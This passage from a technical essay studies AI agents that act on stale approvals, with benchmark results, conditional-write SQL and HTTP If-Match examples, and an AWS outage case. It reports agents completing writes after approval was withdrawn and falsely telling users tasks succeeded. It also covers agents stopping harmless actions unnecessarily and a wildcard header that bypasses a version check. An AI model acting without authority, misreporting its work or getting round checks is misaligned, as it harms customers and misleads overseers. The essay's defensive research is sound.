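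An automatic rule did worse. It let short translations on low-risk subjects skip review if they passed checks of terminology and structure. It skipped a further 8.21 per cent of all translation reviews, but the recorded human decision was different in about 63 per cent of these added cases (5.20 per cent of all reviews). The rule was therefore a poor substitute for asking the editors, although the different decisions do not prove it wrong, since editors often polish text that is already acceptable. In the account example, a company would take a similar risk if it approved this month's deletions because the manager had approved last month's under the same rule.

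## Whether the agent notices that production has changed

An approval record that lists its premises is useful only if something compares them with production before the commit. The simplest arrangement is for the agent to make the comparison. The service that carries out the action then doesn't have to be modified, and a language model can often tell which changes matter without a rule for every case. This works only if the model runs again after production changes and before the commit, learns of the change, and acts on it.

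### A change in the middle of a task

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting write to a test service. The instructions allowed the write only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparatory step or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Each task ran with two different changes, for 36 runs per model in each of three conditions. In the silent condition, the agent got no signal. In the notice condition, the result of the preparatory step came with a factual message about the change. In the status condition, the agent had a tool to check the current status.

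The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with a write it no longer had authority to make. The services in these runs did not check authority themselves.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a status query after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
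| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless work. The runs that weren't refused may not be typical. Qwen completed only 55 of the 72 runs in which nothing changed, while GPT and Sonnet completed all 72, so Qwen's 26 silent failures don't show that it is more careful than Gemma.

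The notice itself seems to have made the difference. Santos-Grueiro also compared 127 pairs of runs across the five models. Both runs in a pair had the same task and the same change, but only one had a notice. The agent had behaved identically in both runs up to the change, and the notice came before any write. The agent finished without authority in 107 of the silent runs and 11 of the runs with a notice.

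A notice only helps, though, if it arrives before the agent sends the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the agent had sent the write together with the preparatory step. The sample is also small, and the tasks were artificial. Sonnet had no failures in 36 trials, but Santos-Grueiro estimates that its true failure rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

The status tool helped GPT almost as much as the notice, but only because GPT used it, which it does not always do. In a separate test, agents fixed a bug in a software library and then tried to publish the result. Their release instructions named a command for checking the approval, which the owner revoked after the agent had read it. In 12 such runs, GPT, Fable and Sonnet never checked the status before first trying to publish, and only the receiving service stopped them. In 12 more runs, the service did not check the approval,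 and the agents published every time. Their code passed its tests, so nothing in the result looked wrong.

### Changes the agent could have read

Some of the silent failures were unavoidable because the agents' ordinary reading tools could show only 14 of the 36 changes, such as a new version of a record or a step that was no longer complete. In the other 22, the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the run, which those tools could not show.

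| Model | Unauthorized completions after readable changes | After unreadable changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 14 | 17 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 14 | 15 of 22 |

The middle column is the fairer measure of attention, because the right-hand column mostly reflects what the operator let the agent see. Even in the middle column, the strongest models failed more than half the time. In the account example, the agent could discover the 37 sign-ins by repeating its query. But if the manager changed their mind at noon and told only a colleague, no query of the accounts table would reveal it.

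### Changes after the agent's last turn

A change can also come so late that the model has no chance to react. Santos-Grueiro tested this with three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent helps a simulated shopper. The tasks were an address change, a return and a cancellation. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that the account's owner could revoke, stored it outside the shop's database, and revoked it immediately before the agent's first write.

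GPT, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each did all three tasks, and all 12 runs made the change without permission. Qwen also made one such change. All of these runs got full marks on the benchmark's official score because it only compares the final database with the expected one. When a status query showed in time that permission had been revoked, every model that received the message did not make the change.

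The 12 unauthorized writes are therefore weak evidence about attention, but they show a problem with judging agents by completed tasks. If a test of the account deletion checked only whether the 41,200 listed accounts were gone, an agent that deleted the accounts of 37 active customers would get full marks. The test should also record whether each write was still authorized when it happened.

LangChain's approval component routinely creates the same situation, because it carries out an approved write without running the model again. In 23 runs across the five models, Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts while writes were waiting for approval. All 28 writes the agents had proposed went through without authority, and a better model would not have prevented this.

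### Allowing for elapsed time

Without any signal that production has changed, an agent could still distrust old information. At 13:40 the list from 10:00 is nearly four hours old, which is reason enough to repeat the query.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models make this judgement as people do. They prepared 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from university degree requirements to stock prices. In each, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on it. The researchers varied the pause before that question. It averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes or 3 hours for stock prices, and 3 minutes, 3 days or 3 months for degree requirements. At least five people judged each of the 5,592 resulting cases, and the researchers kept the 3,016 in which people clearly preferred either a new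 lookup or a direct answer.

A model's score is the average of two shares:

score = ½ × (share of "look it up" cases in which it called a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

Guessing scores about 50 per cent, as does always calling a tool. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, scored just above 55 per cent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 per cent. The timestamps mostly made models call tools more often in both kinds of case. Stating the elapsed time, so that the model didn't have to calculate it, added at most 4 points.

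A general reminder to consider the time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Extra training on such cases greatly improved the open models that Cheng and colleagues tried it on.

The score penalizes a needless lookup and a missed one equally, which is reasonable for a chat assistant. Before a deletion, a missed lookup is much worse, because it could lead to the loss of a customer's account, while a needless one adds only a second or so. An operator can require a fresh lookup before every such action instead of relying on the model to judge how much time has passed.

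Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Su, Wang and colleagues tested newer ones in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) and found a different weakness. In their example, a user books a health check for 6 May, then returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agent has a clock tool and notes on how to prepare for the appointment, but no record of whether the user attended.

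The four models that show their reasoning called the clock in 105 of 112 such turns. Yet in 42 of the 92 classifiable answers, the agent still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 20 of 24 answers, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21. Across several versions of the test, the agent stated in its reasoning that the date had passed but then told the user to prepare anyway in 116 of 346 responses.

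How the agent received the information greatly affected the error rate. Putting the current date in the user's request cut the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. A note that gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed cut it from 73 to 0 of 123. An agent resuming a deletion is therefore likely to do better with "37 of the listed accounts have signed in since 10:00" than with the current time alone. But giving the agent a conclusion can lead to a new mistake. About half the answers that followed the note contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had told the agent whether the user went. Some of that wording was hedged.

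### Persisting with a plan that no longer works

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu et al., 2026) tests longer tasks in which a change breaks the agent's plan partway through. In one task, the agent has to deliver insulin to a clinic, but an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours after the vehicle leaves. The agent can discover this by querying the hours again, and then has to arrange a faster delivery. Of the benchmark's 227 tasks, 30 become impossible, and the agent has to say so.

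The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 34.51 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 33.19 per cent. Small models did much worse, with Llama 3.1 8B at 5.14 per cent. Opus completed 42 per cent of the easy tasks and 24 per cent of the hard ones. On the impossible tasks, Opus recognised and reported the problem 52 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts helped only partly. When three models were given eight attempts at each task and needed only one success, the best of them still solved less than 50 per cent.

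Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and describe acting on an outdated state as a dominant failure. The agent typically keeps calling the same tools with similar arguments, for example by retrying a blocked route, instead of checking what has changed. Other agents notice that something is wrong but misread the cause, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. Still others adjust the plan but never check that the new one meets the user's needs.

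The paper does not count how often each failure occurred, so 35 per cent is not the rate at which agents notice a change. An agent can notice a change immediately and still fail to find a new plan. All four models that the researchers also tested without the changes scored higher, so the changes do cause part of the difficulty.

The models tested in *STT-Arena* date from May 2026 or earlier. The closest newer results come from *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark of agents in physical environments that includes 15 tasks with timing requirements. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 5, met all the timing requirements in 10 of those tasks. OpenAI's Codex did so in 8, whether it ran Astra or Sol. The two benchmarks' tasks are too different for these results to measure progress, but the newer models still failed some timing requirements.

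### Repeating a call that used to work

An agent can also rely on outdated knowledge of how a service works. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail client and gave an agent two similar tasks, changing one detail of the interface after the first. In one case, the agent schedules a meeting by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then rename the field "guests". In the second task, the agent writes "attendees" again, even though the tool definition shows the new name. The service accepts the call but ignores the unknown field, so it stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent reports that it has scheduled the meeting.

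The experiment covered six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. Some of the changes altered what a number meant, for example whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation did not explain the number, agents with up-to-date experience succeeded in all tasks and agents with outdated experience in 23 per cent. Agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 63 per cent, because the meaning they assumed was sometimes right. With complete documentation, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but agents with outdated experience still succeeded in only 26 to 49 per cent.

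Experience seems to have lowered agents' success rates by making them stop checking the documentation. At most 6 per cent of experienced agents searched it before their first write. Success fell with more practice, from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten. Storing the experience in a memory file or a reusable script reduced the harm but did not remove it. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user it had done the job.

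This matters for previews and staging runs because they give the agent this kind of experience. Suppose an agent deletes test accounts in staging with the option "dry_run" set to false, and production runs a newer version of the service that has renamed the option. The agent may well repeat the old call, and the result then depends on how the service handles an unrecognized field.

Reading the stored result after writing helped most consistently. In one part of the study, 97 runs used the old form and then read back the result, and 94 of them corrected the mistake. Of the 184 runs that used the old form and didn't read back, 183 failed. An explicit instruction to read back and correct raised the success rate to 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent without it, but took more than twice the usual number of model calls. Reading back works well for a mistake like a meeting created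 without participants, but if the agent has wrongly deleted an account or sent an email, it finds the mistake too late.

### Sending notices

*CoAgent (2026)* describes two ways to correct an outdated reading in an agent's context. The surrounding program can trigger a new read or send the agent a message about the change. The service study shows that a message can work well, depending on its content. When Xu and colleagues used a general announcement that the service had been updated, with a pointer to the documentation, success rose only from 46 to 50 per cent.

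Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of message on 40 questions. The agent read a file containing a false fact, which the researchers corrected immediately afterwards. The alert named only the changed file. In the "forced comparison", the agent had to look at the old and new text side by side before answering. In the last column, their program Concord replaced the outdated text in the agent's context or, after a larger edit, removed it and made the agent read the file again.

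| Model | No signal | Alert | Forced comparison | Refreshed context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The alert worked when it led the agent to look again. GLM answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not. An alert should therefore name the record, give its old and new values, and identify which part of the approved action they affect.

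The notice also has to reach the right agents. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) argues that a new fact must reach every open decision that depends on it. If the agent in the account example has split the list among three other agents, notice of a sign-in has to reach the one handling that account. If an agent is paused for approval, the system has to keep the notice and deliver it before the agent resumes. In a workflow like LangChain's, where the write directly follows approval, the developer would have to add a model turn between them for the notice to have any effect.

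Warnings can also make an agent too cautious if it can't check them. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the agent saw whether a record had been flagged as invalid and had to commit or stop without rechecking it. GPT committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also stopped all 54 harmless ones, explaining that it needed to recheck them. Sonnet committed none of the flagged actions and only 22 of the 54 harmless ones. An agent that receives warnings should also have a tool for reading the current state.

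### Supplying fresh readings

Replacing the old reading means the agent doesn't have to weigh a warning against text it has already accepted. Concord got every answer right and used 41 to 53 per cent fewer tokens than the forced comparison. The conditions were favourable, however. All the sources were local files, and the program detected only edits made through one tool. It would have missed a colleague's edit in a text editor, just as a system that monitors only the agents' writes would miss a customer signing in.

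Concord also does not update the agent's own conclusions. If the agent has already written "all 41,200 accounts are dormant, proceed" in its plan, replacing the original list does not change that sentence. The operator should have the agent redo the plan from the new reading, or at least point out which lines depend on it.

Refreshing an agent's observations may help partly because it interrupts the agent. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) tested recovery in 65 tasks where the agent had been using outdated observations. A full refresh raised the success rate by 13.85 percentage points, and a refresh with its content removed raised it by 10.77 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams that test refreshes can include an empty one to check whether their agents use the new information.

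### Reading before each write

An instruction to read the current state before every write is easy to add, but its position affects whether agents follow it. Xu and colleagues put an instruction to check the documentation in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Agents followed it in 98 per cent of first tasks but only 4 per cent of later ones, and success after the interface change fell from 46 to 29 per cent. When they put the same instruction next to the new request, every agent checked and success rose to 99 per cent. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent still checked it, but success was only 25 per cent because the answer was missing.

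That experiment concerned documentation, and live data may give different results, but it still suggests two precautions. The instruction should be repeated with each write request, since an agent may stop following a general rule after a few successes. It should also name the fact to check. "Query the last sign-in of every account in this batch" is better than "check that nothing has changed", which an agent might satisfy by counting the rows.

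A developer can make reading the sign-in times more reliable by building it into the program that runs the tools, so that every proposed deletion first returns the current times to the model. The model then gets the times without having to request them, but what it does next still depends on how it interprets them. Su and colleagues found that a model can state the relevant fact in its reasoning and then act against it.

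Even an agent that reads the right fact and draws the right conclusion needs time to do so. At the sign-in rate in the account example, if a model takes ten seconds between reading the list and starting the deletion, there is about a 2.8 per cent chance that at least one listed customer signs in during that time. If the job ran every day, this would happen about ten times a year. A notice sent in those ten seconds may arrive after the model has issued the command. Only the service that receives the write can rule out a change in between, by checking that the premises still hold and applying the write in a single step.

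## Re-checking and committing in a single step

The simplest protection against a long wait is to repeat the check just before writing. At 13:40 the agent in the account example can rerun its query, drop the 37 accounts whose owners have signed in, and send a deletion for the other 41,163. This shortens the gap between check and deletion from nearly four hours to perhaps a few seconds.

A slow network, a lock held by another job or a tool that retries its requests can lengthen the gap between the re-check and the commit without the agent knowing.

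### A short gap that became long

The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 began with such a delay, after which a worker wrote an old address plan over a much newer one. According to AWS's summary, the worker made a single check, then updated a list of endpoints (the names at which programs reach the service), each in a separate transaction. It had to retry whenever another worker was updating the same endpoint. Each retry made the original check older, but the worker never repeated it.

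The worker would normally have finished quickly, which probably helped hide the flaw. A condition inside each transaction, allowing the write only if the endpoint's current plan was older than the new one, would have prevented the overwrite however long the delay.

The clean-up program also needed to check that no endpoint was using the old plan, in the same step as deleting it. With that check, customers would probably have received outdated addresses instead of none.

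The deletion left the records in a state that none of the workers could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They identified the cause 50 minutes after the outage began and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. AWS switched off the planner and the workers worldwide. It said before restarting them it would fix the race condition and add protections against applying incorrect plans.

### A second look in the browser

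Browsers offer no operation that checks a page and clicks in one step, so a browser agent can do little better than check the page again before clicking. Jiang and colleagues measured how much this second check helps. They first tested ten open-source agents without it, on nine purpose-built web pages and five live sites. The tests covered three kinds of change between the agent's observation and its action.

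| Kind of change | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 5 |
| Data | A ticket rises from 500 to 700 dollars after the agent has confirmed that it costs no more than 600 | 7 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 2 |

Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood the five layout changes but failed in the remaining nine cases. Those three tell the browser which element to click, such as a link, so the click either reaches that element or fails. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates hits whatever has moved there. Midscene, one of the seven, reads the page's structure but still clicks at coordinates. Naming the element does not protect against changed data, because the "buy" button is the same element whether the price is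 500 dollars or 700. A fixed list of account numbers has the same weakness in the account example.

These results do not show how often agents fail in daily use, because the researchers chose when their own pages changed. In the five cases on live sites, the pages changed on their own, but two of those cases only asked the agent to report a price, and an outdated answer counted as a failure.

While the model is planning, the defence uses two standard browser features to record changes to the page. One records added or removed elements, altered text and changes to certain attributes, and the other records changes in the size of elements. Immediately before the action, the program checks these records. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the program cancels it and alerts the user.

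Jiang and colleagues added this step to one of the seven agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each case ten times. They counted a case as failed if any run went wrong. The share of failed cases fell from 100 per cent to 0, and the step added less than 0.05 seconds to each action. Telling the agent in its system prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

The count covers only wrong actions, and the page changed in every case, so a program that cancelled every action would also have scored 0. When a login code expires, cancelling prevents a late submission but does not log the user in. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses, but they do not report how often this happens.

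About 0.13 seconds pass between the last check of the page and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. The researchers tested this gap by trying to change the page during it. If planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, with every duration equally likely, a change at a fixed moment within that range has at most a 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent, chance of landing in the gap. Real delays are less regular than this assumption. In the trials, a change at 13 seconds succeeded 2 times in 1,000, and a change at a random moment succeeded 3 times in 1,000.

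The gap between the re-check and the action poses little risk for a page that changes once, but a share price that updates every three seconds would change during the gap about 4 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the gap by accepting an action together with a condition, for example that the target element is still in the same place. Databases and many web services already accept conditional writes.

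### Sending the condition with the write

In a conditional write, the agent sends a premise along with the change, and the service tests the premise and applies the change in one atomic step. The most common form is a version check, which uses the version number in the row's version column. Suppose an agent wants to move customer 1042 to a cheaper plan. It reads the customer's row, finds version 7, and later sends:

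```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET plan = 'basic', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 1042 AND version = 7;
```

The database locks the row so that nobody else can change it, tests the condition against the current row, and writes only if the condition holds. It then reports how many rows it changed. If a colleague has edited the row in the meantime, it is at version 8 and the update changes nothing. If two agents send such an update at the same moment, the database handles one first, and the second changes nothing because the row is already at version 8.

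The check is now as reliable for a version read three hours ago as for one read a second ago, although a longer wait makes a refusal more likely.

This protection can fail in two ways. The database does not treat "0 rows changed" as an error, so a tool that only passes on "query completed" would lead the agent to report a change that never happened. Every program that edits the row also has to raise the number. The check will miss edits from any script that doesn't, so it is safer to have the database raise the number automatically.

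Many web services offer the same check through a request header called If-Match. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, an earlier edition of the web's protocol standard, say its purpose is to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work without seeing it. In an example from the cloud software project OpenStack, clients A and B fetch the same resource and receive its ETag, "red57", which labels the current version. Client B sends its changed copy with "If-Match: red57". The label still matches, so the server accepts the change and gives the resource a new label. If A then sends its copy with "red57", the server refuses it.

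In the survey company Cint's API, an update request returns 200 if the label matches and the update succeeds, and 412, "Precondition Failed", if somebody has changed the resource (Cint, 2025). Resending the request with the old label will fail every time (http.dev), so a tool should not treat a 412 as a temporary network fault. According to the same guide, "If-Match: *" only requires the resource to exist, so an agent that switches to the asterisk to get past an error would still send the header but lose the version check.

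A successful response does not prove that the server made the comparison. The standard requires a server to evaluate If-Match before it carries out the request. In a mailing-list discussion, a developer wondered whether this applies only to servers that choose to handle the header, and Thomson (2025) seemed to agree that it does. Reschke (2025) quoted an explanation in the same discussion that clients cannot expect a server to honour a condition it does not support. A developer can check for support by sending an update to a test record with an invented label in the If-Match header. The server will return 412 if it supports the header and make the change if it ignores it.

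### Deleting only the accounts that are still dormant

For the account deletion, the condition can be that each account's last sign-in time is still the one in the approval record. Suppose the company stores these times with the account numbers in a table called approved_accounts, under approval number 318. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, one statement can then delete the accounts that still match and report the others:

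```sql
WITH deleted AS (
  DELETE FROM accounts a
  USING approved_accounts p
  WHERE p.approval_id = 318
    AND a.id = p.account_id
    AND a.last_sign_in = p.last_sign_in
  RETURNING a.id
)
SELECT account_id AS skipped
FROM approved_accounts
WHERE approval_id = 318
  AND account_id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM deleted);
```

The first part of the statement deletes an account only if it is on the approved list and its last sign-in time matches the one the manager's approval was based on. The second part lists every approved account that the first part did not delete. At 13:40 the statement deletes 41,163 accounts and returns 37 account numbers. It does not delete the 12 newly dormant accounts because they are not on the approved list.

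If a customer signs in while the statement is running, the outcome depends on which operation reaches the row first. If the sign-in is first, the deletion waits for it to finish, reads the new sign-in time and skips the account. PostgreSQL does this in its default mode, but in stricter modes it may stop with an error instead. If the deletion is first, the sign-in waits and then finds no account. The statement therefore never deletes an account after a recorded sign-in, but a customer who signs in a moment too late still loses theirs. Smaller batches reduce this risk.

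The agent should not describe all 37 accounts as active, because the list would also include any account that a colleague had already deleted. It would also include never-used accounts whose last sign-in is empty, because SQL does not treat two empty values as equal. That error is harmless, and replacing the "=" between the two sign-in times with "IS NOT DISTINCT FROM" corrects it.

The statement relies on the company recording every sign-in on the account's own row. If a separate login service stores the sign-in times and copies them over each night, the row can stay unchanged all day even if the customer has signed in.

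### Premises about other records

A version check on one record doesn't detect changes to the other records that the decision depends on. Suppose an organisation has two administrators, Ana and Ben, and Ana hasn't signed in for two years. An agent may delete inactive users as long as the organisation keeps at least one administrator.

| Time | Agent | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads Ana's record, at version 4, and sees that Ben is also an administrator | |
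| 10:05 | | Deletes Ben's record on condition that it is still at version 9, which it is |
| 10:10 | Deletes Ana's record on condition that it is still at version 4, which it is | |

Both version checks pass because nobody edited either record before its deletion, but the organisation now has no administrator. The agent's decision depended on Ben's record, which its own write did not touch.

The agent could add a condition to its deletion that another administrator must exist. That would be enough here, since the colleague finished five minutes earlier. But it can fail if two such deletions overlap. A database normally hides unfinished changes from other users, so each check still finds the other administrator and both deletions go ahead. Database specialists call this write skew. To prevent it, both deletions must change or lock the same record.

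One way is to keep the number of administrators on the organisation's own row. Before deleting Ana, the agent's transaction runs:

```sql
UPDATE organisations
SET admin_count = admin_count - 1
WHERE id = 12 AND admin_count > 1;
```

If the update changes one row, the transaction deletes Ana and commits. If it changes none, the transaction stops. A second deletion has to wait until the first releases the organisation's row. It then finds a count of 1 and changes nothing. This check works only if every program that adds or removes an administrator also updates the count. The same method enforces the daily credit limit that Peng and Wu describe, by adding 1 to the team's total only if the result is at most 10.

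The transaction can instead lock all of the organisation's administrator records, count them, and delete Ana's only if another remains. This needs no extra column, but every program that removes administrators must take the same locks. Locking existing rows does not work when the check is that something does not exist, such as "this customer has no open orders", because there is no row to lock and somebody can still add one after the check.

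Databases also have a strict mode, called serializable, which guarantees that transactions give the same result as if they had run one after another. It would stop one of the two deletions with an error, but only if all the transactions involved use this mode. The agent's transaction must also count the administrators itself, because the database has no record of a count from 10:00 that exists only in the model's context.

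Wang (2026) presents *Matoi*, a design for deciding when an earlier analysis of an agent's action still applies. Its general rule is that the system that owns the data must check any changeable fact behind a commit, in the same sequence in which it applies changes. Wang adds that several fresh readings may not be consistent with each other. For example, an agent may reread Ana's record and then Ben's just before the deletion, but Ben may be gone by the time it acts.

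### Approvals kept in another service

Santos-Grueiro compared a separate re-check with an atomic one in three small test services: a web page, a ticket system and a system for coordinating several agents. The tests covered four legitimate and four unauthorized actions in each service. Every defence allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The table shows how many of the 12 unauthorized ones got through.

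| Reason to refuse | No check | Separate re-check | Atomic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something relevant changed before the re-check | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Something relevant changed after the re-check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forged evidence | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Only three of the re-check's nine failures happened because something changed after it ran. The other six happened because it looked at the record and did not test all the evidence for the approval. A more thorough re-check could have caught those six, but no re-check can catch a later change. The services were built to enforce the rule that separated the legitimate cases from the others, so the atomic check's zeros show that the mechanism works, but not that a company will remember to list every relevant fact.

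An atomic check can also test the wrong fact. In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro kept approvals in one service and tickets in another, then withdrew the approval while the ticket stayed at version 7. Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs.

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| If-Match on the ticket | Write goes through | Write goes through |
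| Rereading both services first | Refused | Write goes through |
| Single-use permit from the approval service | Refused | Refused |

If-Match worked correctly, since the ticket was at version 7. The withdrawal changed a record in the approval service, which the header does not cover. The approval service issues no permit for a withdrawn approval, and the ticket service uses up the permit in the same step as the write. In this experiment, every withdrawal came before the permit was issued, so the result does not cover later withdrawals, which take effect only when the permit expires.

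If a permit's lifetime is too short, legitimate actions fail. In a load test with 16 workers sharing one client program, the median delay between receiving a permit and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost all permits valid for 100 milliseconds expired before use. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95 per cent of the writes succeeded, as long as the workers wrote to different records.

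Expiry times also caused trouble in the AWS outage. After the DNS repair, the system that manages AWS's rented servers had to renew its leases on so many machines that leases timed out before it finished, which created more work. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and it took until 5:28 to restore all the leases.

A permit is unnecessary if the approval and the record are in the same place. If the company keeps approvals in the accounts database, the transaction that deletes the record can first lock the approval's row and confirm that nobody has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro did something similar with Git, using one transaction to confirm that the approval was unchanged and that the branch had not moved since the agent read it. The LangChain workflow had carried out 28 outdated writes. When Santos-Grueiro repeated the same cases with a check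 in front of the tool, the check refused all 28.

If an outside company applies the change and doesn't accept conditions on the request, the gap between check and commit stays open. Wang observes that withdrawing a permission locally cannot recall a request that has already been sent. For a refund through a payment company, checking again just before sending the request can only shorten the gap.

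### Which changes should stop the write

An atomic check blocks the commit whenever its condition fails, even if the change that made it fail was harmless, so the developer has to decide which facts to include in the condition. Wang works through the example of an agent that refunds a customer 73 dollars and notifies the company's helpdesk. The agent's permission covers refunds of up to 100 dollars, and company policy currently limits them to 80.

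| Change after the agent has prepared the refund | Does the earlier analysis of its effects still hold? | May the refund go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Yes | Yes, if permission and budget are still in order |
| The refund becomes 50 dollars | No | Yes, if the permission allows the amount to vary and the budget covers it |
| The notification now goes to an address outside the company | No | Not as planned, because the permission does not cover that address |
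| The company lowers its limit to 40 dollars | Yes | No |
| Different software carries out the workflow | Perhaps | Only if the original permission allows the replacement |

The change in the fourth row is the easiest to miss because the refund would still do what the agent expected, and only the rule about it has changed. The conditions therefore have to cover both what the action will do and whether the company still allows it. For the account deletion, a new sign-in affects the first and a manager's loss of authority over customer data affects the second, while a corrected postal address affects neither.

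The developer must also choose between comparing values and comparing versions. If the company lowers the refund limit to 40 dollars and then restores it to 80, the value is the same as before but the version is not. Comparing values is enough for a limit, but not where the history matters. Wang notes that restoring an old value does not replenish a spent budget or make a used approval valid again. Comparing values also works for the last sign-in time, which only moves forward and so never returns to an earlier value.

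To measure the effect of checking too much, Santos-Grueiro compared conditions that covered only the facts behind each action with a counter that rose with any change in the service. In nine cases where the change was harmless, such as a new approval for a different action, the narrow conditions allowed the action and the counter blocked it. Both blocked the six actions that had lost their authority, so the counter blocked many more actions without improving safety.

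Applying If-Match to a whole ticket causes a milder form of this fault, because a new comment can block an unrelated change. In each round of the load test, 16 workers tried to update one record at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. Its write raised the record's version, so the other 15 failed whether or not their changes conflicted with it.

Re-checking only the parts of an analysis that no longer apply saves little computing time. Wang compared this with checking everything again on 144 made-up inputs and found that it reduced total computing time by 3.5 per cent in JavaScript and 1.8 per cent in Python. The better reason to re-check selectively is that it leads to fewer needless refusals.

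Selecting too few conditions is more dangerous than selecting too many. Wang gives the example of a hidden setting that makes an unchanged action also export customer data. If the list of conditions omits that setting, the check passes and nobody notices. An unnecessary condition is noticed as soon as it blocks a legitimate action. For a deletion or a payment, starting with too many conditions and logging which one caused each refusal is therefore safer. The developer can then remove those that only block harmless changes.

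## What to do when changes conflict

A refused write is easy to handle when no other work depends on the refused part. In the account example, the agent leaves out the 37 accounts whose owners have signed in and deletes the rest. Recovery is harder if the agent has already used the outdated data in other work, or if another agent is still changing the same records. For these cases, the system can lock records in advance, give each agent its own copy of them, make an agent start again, or have the agent repair only the affected steps.

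### Two careful agents and a faulty result

*CoAgent* reports a test in which two agents worked on a live Kubernetes cluster at the same time. A faulty update had left three programs, including one called geo, with the wrong image (the packaged software that Kubernetes runs). Agent A had to find every affected program and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of geo, an extra copy with the same image that would later take a small share of live traffic.

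| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists the programs and finds three with the wrong image | |
| 4.5 s | | Reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one |
| 6.1 s | | Creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | Restores the right image in the three programs | |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. A saw the canary listed in its final check but judged it to be outside its task. No copies of the canary were running yet, so the fault would have stayed hidden until the release sent customers to it.

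Running the agents one after the other would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found a fourth faulty program, the canary. A version check on each write would not have helped, because nobody else edited the objects either agent wrote to. As with the two administrators, each agent's decision depended on something only the other changed.

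### Locking in advance

With locking, an agent takes a lock on each record before reading it and a stricter one before changing it. It keeps all its locks until it finishes, so nobody else can change the records it based its decisions on.

A database transaction usually holds its locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold them for minutes while its model reasons between steps. Agents also read widely, for example by listing a whole cluster, so they lock many things they will never change. In the account example, locks held from 10:00 to 13:40 would stop all 41,200 listed customers from signing in, because each sign-in updates the customer's row.

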